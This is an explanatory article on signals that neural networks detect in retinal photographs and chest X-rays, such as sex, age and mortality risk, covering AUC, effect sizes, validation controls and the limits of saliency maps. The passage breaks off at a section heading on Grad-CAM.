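# Signals that neural networks read in medical images and clinicians cannot see

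## What a hidden signal is and how one is shown to exist

A hidden signal is information about a patient in a medical image or recording that a trained neural network can use but a specialist cannot normally see. Neural networks are programs that learn to make predictions from examples. Researchers have trained them to estimate age, sex, heart risk and self-reported race from X-rays, brain scans, photographs of the retina and recordings of the heart's electrical activity, often with little idea at first of what the networks were using.

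A patient's sex is a clear example of a hidden signal in retinal photographs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists a hundred pairs of fundus photographs, which are colour photographs of the back of the eye. Each pair showed one man's retina and one woman's, and the doctors had to pick the man's. They got 51.62% right, statistically no better than chance. A Google team, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), had already reported a network with an AUC of 0.97 for sex in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. An AUC of 0.97 means that the network would rank such a pair correctly about 97% of the time.

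### How a network learns a label no doctor can see

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score through a long chain of arithmetic. The Google network's chain had 22 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, which started at random values. During training, the network scores a photograph, and the training program compares the score with the known label and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This process repeats for each photograph, and Poplin and colleagues had about 1.78 million photographs from 284,335 patients.

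This procedure does not require a person who can see the answer in the image. When a network learns to detect diabetic eye disease, the labels usually come from doctors who graded the photographs, so the network is copying an existing skill. The label for a patient's sex, by contrast, comes from the patient's file. The network can reduce its error by using any pattern in the pixels that goes along with the label, whether or not anyone has named it.

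Ophthalmologists have never practiced guessing a patient's sex from the retina. They have no reason to, since the patient is sitting in front of them, and nobody tells them whether a guess is right. Training corrects a network on every image, and the network can add up many differences that are each too faint to notice.

How well a network predicts a trait from an image depends heavily on the number of training examples. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 with roughly 174,000 training images, while Delavari and colleagues reached at most 0.73 with 3,306. Performance also depends on the patients. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached only 0.80 with 135,667 fundus photographs from a mixed hospital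 population. A modest AUC is therefore weak evidence that an image lacks the information, since it may only mean that one network, with one set of patients, failed to extract it.

### What an AUC measures

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots, for every possible cut-off on the score, the share of positive cases above the cut-off against the share of negative cases above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) traces this equivalence to Bamber and credits Hanley and McNeil with making it widely known.

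Suppose three men score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three women score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, where a high score means "male". The man scores higher in eight of the nine possible man-woman pairs; the exception is the man at 0.4 with the woman at 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. The pair-counting formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) counts a tie as half a win, so if the woman at 0.3 had scored 0.4 instead, the AUC would have been 7.5/9, or 0.83.

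The doctors' 51.62% and the network's 0.97 are on the same scale because, when an observer has to choose between two images, one from each group, the expected share of correct choices equals that observer's AUC. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) applies this result to human readers as well as mathematical ones.

An AUC of 0.97 differs from 97% accuracy, though people often confuse the two. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, reports the Google result as "an accuracy of up to 97%". Accuracy is the share of single images that the network labels correctly, without comparing each to a second image, and for a good network it is usually lower than the AUC.

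### From AUC to effect size

Medical researchers usually describe a difference between two groups with an effect size, d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by their shared standard deviation. AUC and d both measure how separated the groups are, so researchers can convert one to the other to compare a network with a feature measured by hand.

Suppose the scores in both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width σ, centred on μ₁ for the positive cases and μ₀ for the negative ones. Draw one case from each group and subtract the second score from the first. The result also follows a normal curve, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation σ√2, because the two variances add. The positive case wins whenever the difference is above zero. The chance of that is Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Since (μ₁ −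 μ₀)/σ is d,

AUC = Φ(d/√2), and in reverse, d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the relation and checked it on 9,298 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart attacks. Using age alone to predict who would die within 30 days gave an AUC of 0.759. The formula, using only the average and spread of age among those who died and those who survived, gave 0.760. In their simulations, the formula matched the actual AUC less closely as the distributions became more lopsided.

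At d = 0.25, d/√2 is 0.177 and the AUC is 0.57. A feature on which men and women differ by a quarter of a standard deviation sorts 57 pairs in 100 correctly, against 50 for guessing. An AUC of 0.97 gives Φ⁻¹(0.97) = 1.881 and a d of about 2.66. By Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, a d of 0.8 is already large, although *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes these benchmarks as arbitrary. Values beyond 3 are rare in practice, according to *Not normal*, a 2026 simulation study. A network's raw scores need not follow normal curves, so the 2.66 is an equivalent, the gap between two normal curves that would produce the same AUC.

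The same assumptions allow a rough estimate of accuracy. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the cut-off is halfway between the two curves, the share of correct labels is Φ(d/2), which is 91% for the Google network. For an AUC of 0.93 the formula gives 85%, and Korot and colleagues measured 86.5%.

A measured difference can be real and still explain almost none of what a network is doing. Delavari and colleagues found a sex difference in the brightness of the ring around the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), with an effect size of d = 0.243. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to d = 2.66. For independent features, the squares of the effect sizes add up, so it would take about 113 features of d = 0.25 to match that AUC. Features that overlap, such as the number of vessel branches and their total length, usually add less.

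### Ruling out a false result

A network with millions of parameters can memorise its training images, so its score on those images is poor evidence of how well it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some patients out of training and test the network on them. Poplin and colleagues used one small set to decide when to stop training and took their published figures from separate patients: 12,026 from UK Biobank, a British research study of volunteers, and 999 from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups.

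The training and test sets must not share patients, since one person often contributes several photographs. If a man's left eye is in the training set and his right eye is in the test set, the network may do well by recognising something about him. Delavari and colleagues kept all of each patient's images in the same set. Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, list possible patient overlap between datasets as a weakness of the Korot study.

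External validation is a harder test because the patients come from a hospital or dataset not used in training. The Google figure of 0.97 was not externally validated, since its test patients, though new, came from the same two sources as the training patients. In 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot and colleagues did test their model on outside data, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% within UK Biobank to 78.6% on 252 photographs from another centre. With so few photographs, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the fall is probably real, but most of the signal remained.

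Such a drop could come from different cameras, different patients, or a cue that existed only in the first dataset. Success is also ambiguous, because external validation will not reveal a misleading cue if every hospital shares it.

The shuffled-label control guards against a different error, a procedure that leaks the answers. Researchers train a second network on the same images by the same method, but with the labels randomly shuffled. The labels no longer relate to the images, so the network's AUC on new patients should be near 0.5. If it is well above that, something in the procedure is leaking the answers. When Delavari and colleagues ran this check on two test sets, the network trained on the real labels had AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728, and the one trained on shuffled labels had AUCs of 0.480 and 0.422.

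That last number is a little low for pure chance, since its 95% interval stops at 0.495, just below the chance level of 0.5. One likely reason is that the test set held 240 images from only 120 people, and the calculation treated the images as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Another is that a network trained on shuffled labels still learns some arbitrary property, such as overall brightness, which may happen to correlate with sex in either direction. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how much the AUC varies by chance.

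Shuffling the labels can miss some misleading results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article, describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. The control would probably not have exposed this result as misleading, because the association may well have been present in the data, even though it had little to do with beans or knees.

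### Four things a hidden signal may turn out to be

Some signals are recording artefacts, which are traces of the equipment, the clinic or the treatment. Doctors put a drain in the chest of a patient with a collapsed lung, so a network that learns to spot drains will appear to diagnose collapsed lungs but will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting such failures, gives this example and another in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture. Both are examples of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the condition itself.

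A network may also make its prediction by reading a covariate from the image, meaning a known fact about the patient such as age, sex or blood pressure. For example, a network that appears to predict heart attacks from the retina might only be estimating age. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* (Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) lists age, diabetes, hypertension, image quality and the type of machine among the factors that can confound a retinal prediction.

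Matching is one defence. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues matched men and women with diabetic eye disease on age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). Their networks still predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. A small age difference remained (d = 0.16), but by the formula above, age alone would give an AUC of only about 0.55. The matched covariates therefore cannot explain most of the signal, though an unmatched one might.

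Another kind of hidden signal comes from anatomy that doctors already know about but do not measure finely enough by eye. A Japanese group could tell the sexes apart with a score of 77.9% by combining standard measurements of the angles of retinal vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc, and the colour around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a 2023 follow-up, gives that figure as an AUC, whereas Delavari and colleagues cite it as an accuracy. Either way, it is lower than the best networks' score.

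The last possibility is that the network uses a feature nobody had described. This is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out the other three. A single network can also use all four at once.

### Stages of explanation

Showing that a signal exists is the first step in explaining it, and research on a signal can stall at any of the later stages.

1. The signal is real. The network beats chance on held-out patients and on external ones, and a shuffled-label control does not.

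2. Researchers have located it. They may use a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an input that most affect the output, or occlusion, which means covering part of the image to see whether the prediction gets worse. Location can mislead. In experiments with fundus photographs, *Mask of Truth* (2025) found that a network could be focusing on the correct region without using the correct feature.

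3. It has a name and a measurement. "Something near the optic disc" does not qualify. The average brightness of a ring around the disc, of stated width and after a stated correction for overall exposure, does, because two laboratories can compute it and compare numbers. A defined, measurable feature that indicates a trait, a disease or a risk is a biomarker.

4. The named feature accounts for the network's accuracy. A simple model that has only the named features should come close to the network's AUC, or the network should fail once they are gone. A lone feature with a d of 0.25 does not come close to 0.97.

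5. The finding replicates and has a physiological cause. Other groups find the same difference in other patients, and someone can say what in the body produces it.

6. Clinicians can use it. They can see or measure the feature themselves, and doing so helps a patient. The first half is possible without the second: after about 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists in the 2023 study could tell male from female retinas 66% of the time, which is of little use to a doctor who already knows the patient's sex. For predictions of disease, Agrawal and colleagues count validation across several centres and prospective clinical trials among the hurdles that remain.

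## Age and cardiovascular risk from retinal photographs and chest X-rays

The journal version of the Google study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. It covered several traits besides sex, but Poplin and colleagues were mainly interested in heart disease. Doctors estimate a patient's risk with calculators that combine facts such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, but those facts are often missing. In one American registry, more than 70% of patients lacked something needed for a 10-year risk score, mostly because nobody had measured their cholesterol. A retinal photograph is quick and cheap, so the team tested whether a network could recover the risk factors from one, and then whether it could predict heart trouble directly.

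### Traits predicted from the retina

The team trained ten copies of a standard image network, Inception-v3, and averaged their outputs. For numerical traits, they reported the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true values, and compared it with the error from guessing the group average for everyone. They also reported R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for.

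| Trait | Network's error | Error from guessing the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UK Biobank) | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age (EyePACS) | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

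The AUC for current smoking was 0.71. The network also predicted recorded ethnicity, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.75 in EyePACS.

Age stands out in this list. The blood sugar result is barely better than a guess, and the blood pressure result is less useful than it sounds. Predicted systolic pressure rose with true pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the network did worst on the patients with the most dangerous readings. Blood pressure also tends to rise with age, so a network that can estimate age can partly predict blood pressure from age alone. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) reported this kind of age effect in retinal images from 3,000 Qatari citizens.

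To find which parts of the photographs held the information, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps with soft attention, a method in which a network learns how much weight to give each region. They trained separate, smaller networks for this, so the maps are only indirect evidence about the networks whose accuracy they published. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each trait, with all the traits shuffled together and unlabeled, and marked the anatomy each map highlighted. They agreed that blood vessels were highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic pressure, 95% for age and 91% for smoking. For body mass index, 99% of the maps highlighted nothing specific, and some highlighted the circular edge of the photograph.

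The vessel findings are plausible, since high blood pressure and smoking both damage vessels. But the maps for diastolic pressure highlighted vessels only 29% of the time and nonspecific areas 97% of the time. Systolic and diastolic pressure are two readings from the same heartbeat, and the networks predicted them about equally well, so they probably used similar parts of the retina for both. If so, the maps are an unreliable guide to what the networks used.

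### Whether the image adds anything to the known risk factors

The team next trained a network to predict major adverse cardiovascular events within five years of the photograph. Only the UK Biobank data included this outcome, and its volunteers were fairly healthy. Among the 11,835 test patients with no previous event, 105 later had one.

| Information used | AUC for an event within five years |
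|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Systolic blood pressure alone | 0.66 |
| Retinal photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index | 0.72 |
| Those five facts and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

The study drew attention because a photograph alone gave an AUC of 0.70, close to that of an established calculator. The rows that combine the photograph with other information do more to explain this result. Adding the photograph to five basic facts raised the AUC by 0.01, and adding it to SCORE did not raise it.

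We would expect this result if the network were only estimating the known risk factors. Exact values for those five factors give an AUC of 0.72. The network can estimate age and sex well and the others roughly, so it should reach about 0.70 without any further information about the heart. The study provides no evidence that anything else in the retina contributed, but it could easily have missed a small contribution because, with only 105 events, each of these AUCs is uncertain by about 0.04 or 0.05 either way.

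### Newer heart-risk models

Later models look better, but the comparisons are often too easy. *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) describes ORAiCLE, a model developed from 165,907 retinal images. It predicted cardiovascular events over five years up to 12% more accurately than a score based on the Framingham equations, a long-established American risk formula. The gain was largest in the people at highest risk. ORAiCLE received each person's age, sex and ethnicity along with the image, and versions with less information did worse, so the image seems to have added something beyond those three facts. But they did not include blood pressure or smoking, the risk factors that a retinal photograph might be expected to supply.

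The same problem affects a more recent and more detailed comparison. *Cross-Modal Iteration Distillation for Robust IHD Screening* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of both eyes from 25,205 UK Biobank participants, of whom 3,775 had ischaemic heart disease, the kind caused by narrowed coronary arteries. Its model builds on RETFound, a large foundation model trained on many unlabelled retinal images so that it can be adapted to particular tasks. Age, sex, smoking and alcohol history gave an AUC of 0.760, the photographs alone gave 0.799, and the two together gave 0.817.

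The retina therefore contains information about heart disease beyond what age, sex and smoking provide. It is unclear how much of this information reflects blood pressure, because Gao and colleagues included neither blood pressure nor cholesterol in the clinical baseline. They also tested screening for existing disease rather than forecasting a first heart attack in a healthy person. Even the combined model had a sensitivity of 63%, so it missed more than a third of the cases.

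*Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies that predict disease elsewhere in the body from retinal images. Representative models for cardiovascular disease and hypertension had AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.87, usually using clinical data as well as the image. Only a minority of the studies tested their model on patients from another place. Many did not check calibration, which is whether, for example, 10% of the people given a 10% risk have an event. Calibration matters here because doctors decide on treatment by whether a patient's risk is above a threshold, and a model can rank patients well while getting all their risks wrong.

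Huang and colleagues conclude that the models still need external validation and prospective studies in practice before they can be adopted safely. A review of research papers cannot show whether particular clinics already use such a product, but it suggests that any clinic doing so lacks sufficient published evidence to support that use.

### The retinal age gap

Because networks predict age so well, researchers became interested in their mistakes. If a network predicts an age of 65 from a 60-year-old's retina, the difference might be noise, or the retina might have aged faster than usual. The retinal age gap is the predicted age minus the real age.

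The raw gap between predicted and actual age is biased. Because a photograph does not determine age exactly, a network can reduce its average error by shifting uncertain predictions toward the ages that were common in training. It therefore overestimates the ages of young people and underestimates those of old people, a pattern known as regression to the mean.

The size of the bias follows from the accuracy. Suppose a network's prediction Ŷ is the average age of all the people whose retinas look like this one. The real age Y is then Ŷ plus an error that is unrelated to Ŷ, so the covariance of Ŷ and Y equals the variance of Ŷ. The slope of a line fitted to predicted age against real age is that covariance divided by the variance of Y:

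slope = Var(Ŷ)/Var(Y) = R².

A network with an R² of 0.80 should therefore have a slope of about 0.8, meaning that its predicted age rises by only about ten months for each extra year of real age.

Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, adapted RETFound to predict age in 71,343 UK Biobank participants. Their R² was 0.80 and their average error 2.85 years. They removed the bias with a standard correction, which starts by fitting the line

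Ŷ = αY + β + ε,

where α is the slope, β is the intercept and ε is how far one person lies from the line. The corrected prediction is (Ŷ − β)/α. Subtracting the real age Y leaves a gap of ε/α, which has no linear relation to age.

If, for example, α = 0.8 and β = 12, the average 70-year-old gets a prediction of 68 and the average 50-year-old gets 52. A 70-year-old whose prediction is 70 has a raw gap of zero, but her retina looks older than those of most people her age. Her corrected age is (70 − 12)/0.8 = 72.5, a gap of 2.5 years.

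The correction can also remove too much. *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality* points out that disease becomes more common with age, so a line fitted to age alone may absorb some of the effect of disease. That study included sex and disease in the fit to separate their effects from that of age.

### What the gap predicts

People with older-looking retinas tend to die somewhat sooner. *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker for mortality risk* found that each year by which a person's retina looked older than their actual age was associated with a 2% higher death rate, after adjustment for other risk factors (95% interval 0% to 3%). It found no significant link between this gap and deaths from cardiovascular disease, which fits poorly with the idea that the gap measures the ageing of blood vessels. *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke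 risk* found a 4% higher risk of stroke per year of gap, but from only 282 strokes, and the interval again extended down to zero.

Trofimova and colleagues followed people for about 15 years and adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and body mass index. Each standard deviation increase in the gap was still associated with 3% to 20% higher rates of death, stroke, dementia, cancer, chronic lung disease and cardiovascular disease. Adding the gap to the model significantly improved how well it ranked people by risk of death, but not by risk of cardiovascular disease overall, where the gap contributed little compared with the usual risk factors.

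These are averages over tens of thousands of people, and the gap between one person's predicted and actual age is much less reliable. When the team applied its network to photographs from the Rotterdam Study in the Netherlands, the predictions were on average 1.94 years too low. The Dutch volunteers may have been healthier, or the camera may have made their retinas look younger. A two-year gap could therefore come from a change of camera alone. In *Evaluating the reproducibility of a deep learning algorithm*, a test on two small groups of healthy people, the average error was about five years or more, as large as the gaps that are supposed to be informative.

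It is also unclear what the gap measures. The network's internal values correlated with the density of the vessels and the number of branches, which both change with age. These features may help explain how the network estimates age, but they correlated only weakly with the gap, so they explain little of why one 60-year-old looks older than another. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with ageing, since one of its strongest genetic links was to a gene for eye pigmentation.

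### Hypertension, diabetes and smoking

If the gap reflects damage to the vessels, people with high blood pressure or diabetes should have older-looking retinas. *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* (Kim, Noh and colleagues, 2020) tested this at a hospital in South Korea. They trained a network on 216,866 photographs from people with no hypertension, diabetes or history of smoking, then applied it to people with those risk factors. The table gives the average predicted age minus the average real age, calculated from the paper's figures.

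| Age group | Healthy | Hypertension | Diabetes | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| 50–59 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 60–69 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| 70–79 | −3.7 | −6.2 | −6.3 | −5.9 |

The predicted ages clearly regress toward the mean in every column of the table. People in their forties with hypertension or diabetes were predicted to be about five months older than healthy people of the same age. People in their seventies with either condition were predicted to be about two and a half years younger than their healthy peers. Smokers were not predicted to be older than non-smokers at any age in the table.

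Kim and colleagues concluded that ageing and vascular disease change the retina in different ways, partly because the R² of their age predictions fell from 0.92 in healthy people to about 0.75 in those with hypertension or diabetes. Most of that fall occurred because R² is lower when ages vary less, and the standard deviation of age was about 16 years in the healthy group but 10 in the other two. The hypertension group's predictions were nearly as precise as the healthy group's, and with the same spread of ages its R² would have been about 0.91.

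The strange result for people in their seventies may come from the way the team divided its data. They split the healthy group's photographs at random and treated photographs of one person on different dates as separate. The healthy test set had 1.2 photographs per person and the training set 2.6, as would be expected if many people were in both. The network may have recognised some of the healthy test patients, which it could not do for patients with hypertension or diabetes.

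In UK Biobank, by contrast, Trofimova and colleagues found larger gaps in smokers and in people with diabetes or hypertension. The gap was only very weakly related to measured traits such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which differed by at most 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of gap. Diabetes, hypertension and smoking therefore probably do age the retina, but only slightly, and a flaw in a study's design could hide the effect or make it appear reversed.

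The Korean team also tested the role of vessels more directly. They used software to erase the vessels from every photograph, filled the gaps from the surrounding background, and trained a new network on the edited images. Its average error for age was 3.19 years, compared with 3.06 with the vessels present. The erasure did remove information, because the AUC for sex fell from 0.97 to 0.68. The heat maps for age had mainly highlighted the vessels, and they still highlighted the same places after the vessels were erased.

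So the network does not need visible vessels to estimate age, even if the maps suggest otherwise. It might still use them, since several parts of the retina may carry the same information. The test is less clear for smokers, because the paper's table shows that the new network overestimated the age of those aged 30 to 59 by about six years on average. The text does not discuss this, and the figures may be a mistake, since some rows of the table repeat the error values from other rows.

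### Death and age from chest X-rays

Radiologists rarely learn what happened to their patients ten years later, so they have had little chance to discover which faint signs on a chest X-ray go with an early death. In *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* (2019), Lu, Ivanov and colleagues trained a neural network, CXR-Risk, to predict death within 12 years from the image alone. The training data were 85,748 X-rays from 41,856 people in PLCO, an American cancer screening trial.

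The researchers then tested the network on 10,464 other PLCO participants. During follow-up, 53% of the people with the highest scores died, compared with 3.8% of those with the lowest. In an external test on NLST, a separate trial in heavy smokers with about six years of follow-up, the figures were 34% and 2.7%. For the 573 people who had a second X-ray because of a problem with the first, the two scores agreed closely (correlation 0.89).

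Age, sex and smoking could again explain much of this. Lu and colleagues therefore adjusted for ten risk factors, including those three, and for nine findings radiologists had reported. After this adjustment, the highest-scoring group still died at 4.8 times the rate of the lowest in PLCO and at 7.0 times the rate in NLST. Adding the score to the risk factors raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 in PLCO and from 0.68 to 0.72 in NLST.

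These gains are modest but statistically clear, unlike the gain from the retinal photograph in the Google study. One reason is that PLCO had 1,402 deaths to analyse, while the Google study had 105 events. The risk factors were also crude. Participants self-reported diabetes and hypertension, and the model had no measurements of blood pressure or cholesterol. Some of what the X-ray added may have been the severity of conditions that the questionnaire recorded only as yes or no.

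The same research group later expressed the risk as an age. Raghu, Weiss and colleagues (2021) developed CXR-Age with X-rays from 116,035 people (*Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs*). They first trained a network to predict actual age, then used it as the starting point for a second model that estimates biological age (Mass General, *Artificial Intelligence Estimates Biological Age, Predicts Mortality From a Chest X-ray*). This second stage used PLCO data to make the estimate a predictor of death (*Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality*).

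CXR-Age was trained on deaths, which makes it a risk score in units of years, whereas the retinal networks were trained only to predict age, so any link between their errors and death was not built in by training. CXR-Age is therefore expected to predict death better than real age does. In PLCO, five extra years of CXR-Age multiplied the death rate by 2.26, compared with 1.77 for five extra years of real age. For cardiovascular deaths, the figures were 2.45 and 1.82.

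Raghu and colleagues found that adding CXR-Age significantly improved a model that already contained real age, risk factors and radiologists' findings, in both PLCO and NLST. In the preoperative study, CXR-Age predicted deaths that were not accounted for by EuroSCORE II, a score surgeons use to estimate the risk of a heart operation.

The proposed explanations for chest X-rays are more familiar than those for the retina. In *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality*, the heat maps often highlighted the heart and the aortic knob, the bulge where the body's main artery arches over. An enlarged heart and a calcified aorta are well-known signs of disease. Other maps highlighted the outline of the breasts and chest wall, which indicate sex and build. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* describes a network trained to predict age in 47,060 healthy adults, which had an average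 error of 2.1 years. Its heat maps highlighted the aortic arch, heart, spine, ribs and soft tissue.

A radiologist can see all of these structures, so the hidden part of the signal may be how finely the network grades them. A radiologist's report records an enlarged heart as present or absent, while a network can use every degree of enlargement. Much of the signal would then be known anatomy, measured more precisely than usual. The maps cannot confirm this, and Lu and colleagues warn that which features of the highlighted anatomy led to a prediction is "open to interpretation". A simple model based on heart size and aortic width, both easy to measure on an X-ray, could show how much of the network's accuracy they explain, but the paper does not include one.

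## Sex from retinal photographs

Several groups have tried to work out how networks tell a man's retina from a woman's. Sex is a convenient test case because almost every patient's file records it. Dieck and colleagues recounted that early guesses included the thickness of the optic nerve, the geometry of the vessels and, less seriously, traces of mascara. According to Delavari and colleagues, the Google team's heat maps for sex highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. These are the most conspicuous structures in any fundus photograph, so the maps did little to narrow down which features the network used.

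### Measuring known anatomy

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) tested how well familiar measurements could predict sex without a neural network. They photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young Japanese volunteers, 76 men and 36 women. They measured the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc, the direction from the disc to the fovea (the small pit at the centre of vision) and the colour of eight small circles around the disc. They fitted a simple statistical model to 111 of the volunteers, predicted the sex of the one left out, and repeated this for everyone. The AUC was 0.779. They call this figure an accuracy in the paper's summary, which is probably why later papers are inconsistent about it.

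Women's optic discs were more oval, one of their main arteries ran closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc was greener and bluer. The team suggested that more red shows through in men because they tend to have a thinner choroid, the layer of vessels behind the retina. They also noted that women's eyes are narrower for their length, like a rugby ball, which would tilt the disc and bring the arteries closer to the centre.

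The published averages suggest that colour accounted for most of the predictive accuracy. In the circle on the temple side of the disc, blue intensity averaged 51.9 in women and 40.3 in men, an effect size of about 0.95. That measurement alone would give an AUC of about 0.75, so the other measurements added little. The difference is probably an overestimate, since it is one of the largest among about 40 measurements in a small group. Delavari and colleagues criticised the study for not correcting for so many tests.

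The same team found the main differences again in a larger group, 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. Women's optic discs were more oval, their vessels were closer to the fovea and the area around the disc was greener. Using 42 measurements, the team predicted sex with an AUC of 0.804, as summarised by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*. This AUC corresponds to d = 1.21, still less than half of the 2.66 that corresponds to the Google network's 0.97.

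### Starting from the network instead

Dieck and colleagues replied to the first Japanese study in a letter. They trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it predicted sex with 82.9% accuracy. They then studied it by occlusion, moving grey squares across each photograph. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the network's prediction in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the central part of the retina, did so in about half.

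The team then tested specific explanations. They drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the boxes' size, position and distance apart barely distinguished men from women. When they looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed the vessels below the disc. The angles between these vessels differed between men and women. Two groups had therefore identified vessel angles using different methods.

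Studies have reached different conclusions about colour, probably because they prepared the images differently. Dieck and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from itself, which sharpens the vessels but evens out the colour. Their network still had an accuracy equivalent to an AUC of about 0.91, so overall colour can explain only part of how networks identify sex.

The letter also reports a test of a genetic hypothesis. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, so a woman's retina is a patchwork of two kinds of cell. If the network used this patchwork, it should classify women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome, as male. It classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome as female, so it does not use the patchwork.

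Finally, the team taught people to judge the angle between two veins on the nose side of the disc. In an online quiz, 210 people practised on 50 photographs and then classified 50 more. They averaged 54% correct, which was better than chance, but the effect size was only about 0.2. People may judge the angle poorly by eye, or the angle may contain little information about sex.

### Which parts of the retina matter

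Korot and colleagues, a group of doctors, built their network with a Google service that requires no programming. They validated it externally on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital. It predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of the eyes without disease at the fovea and 69.4% of those with it. They concluded that the fovea is important for the prediction.

However, testing the network on patients with lesions near the fovea is a poor substitute for masking that area in the images, because these patients often have damage elsewhere in the retina and the network was trained mostly on images from healthy volunteers. The team's saliency maps instead highlighted the optic nerve and the large curved vessels around the macula.

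Korot and colleagues also ran the network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. It classified 77.0% of them correctly, compared with 86.5% of the good ones. Much of the signal therefore remains in blurred or badly lit photographs, which suggests that it comes from coarse features such as brightness, colour and the layout of the large vessels.

In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared 172,170 photographs of different parts of the retina from 9,956 adults in Singapore. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.87 per photograph and 0.94 per person, with about ten photographs per examination.

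| Centre of the photograph | AUC, under 65 | AUC, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Macula | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Periphery | 0.85 | 0.76 |

These differences are small, partly because a photograph centred elsewhere often still includes the disc. In the 649 peripheral photographs that did not show the disc, the AUC fell to 0.69. Betzler and colleagues concluded that the disc is the main structure the network uses. The drop also counts against the mascara theory, since make-up should affect photographs of the periphery too. But the network had probably seen few photographs without a disc during training, so 0.69 may understate how much information the rest of the retina contains.

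When Kim and colleagues erased the vessels, they avoided this problem by training a new network on the edited photographs. Its AUC for sex was also low, at 0.68. All the main vessels pass through the optic disc, so erasing them also changes the disc. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the disc and the vessels leaving it contain much of the signal.

### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

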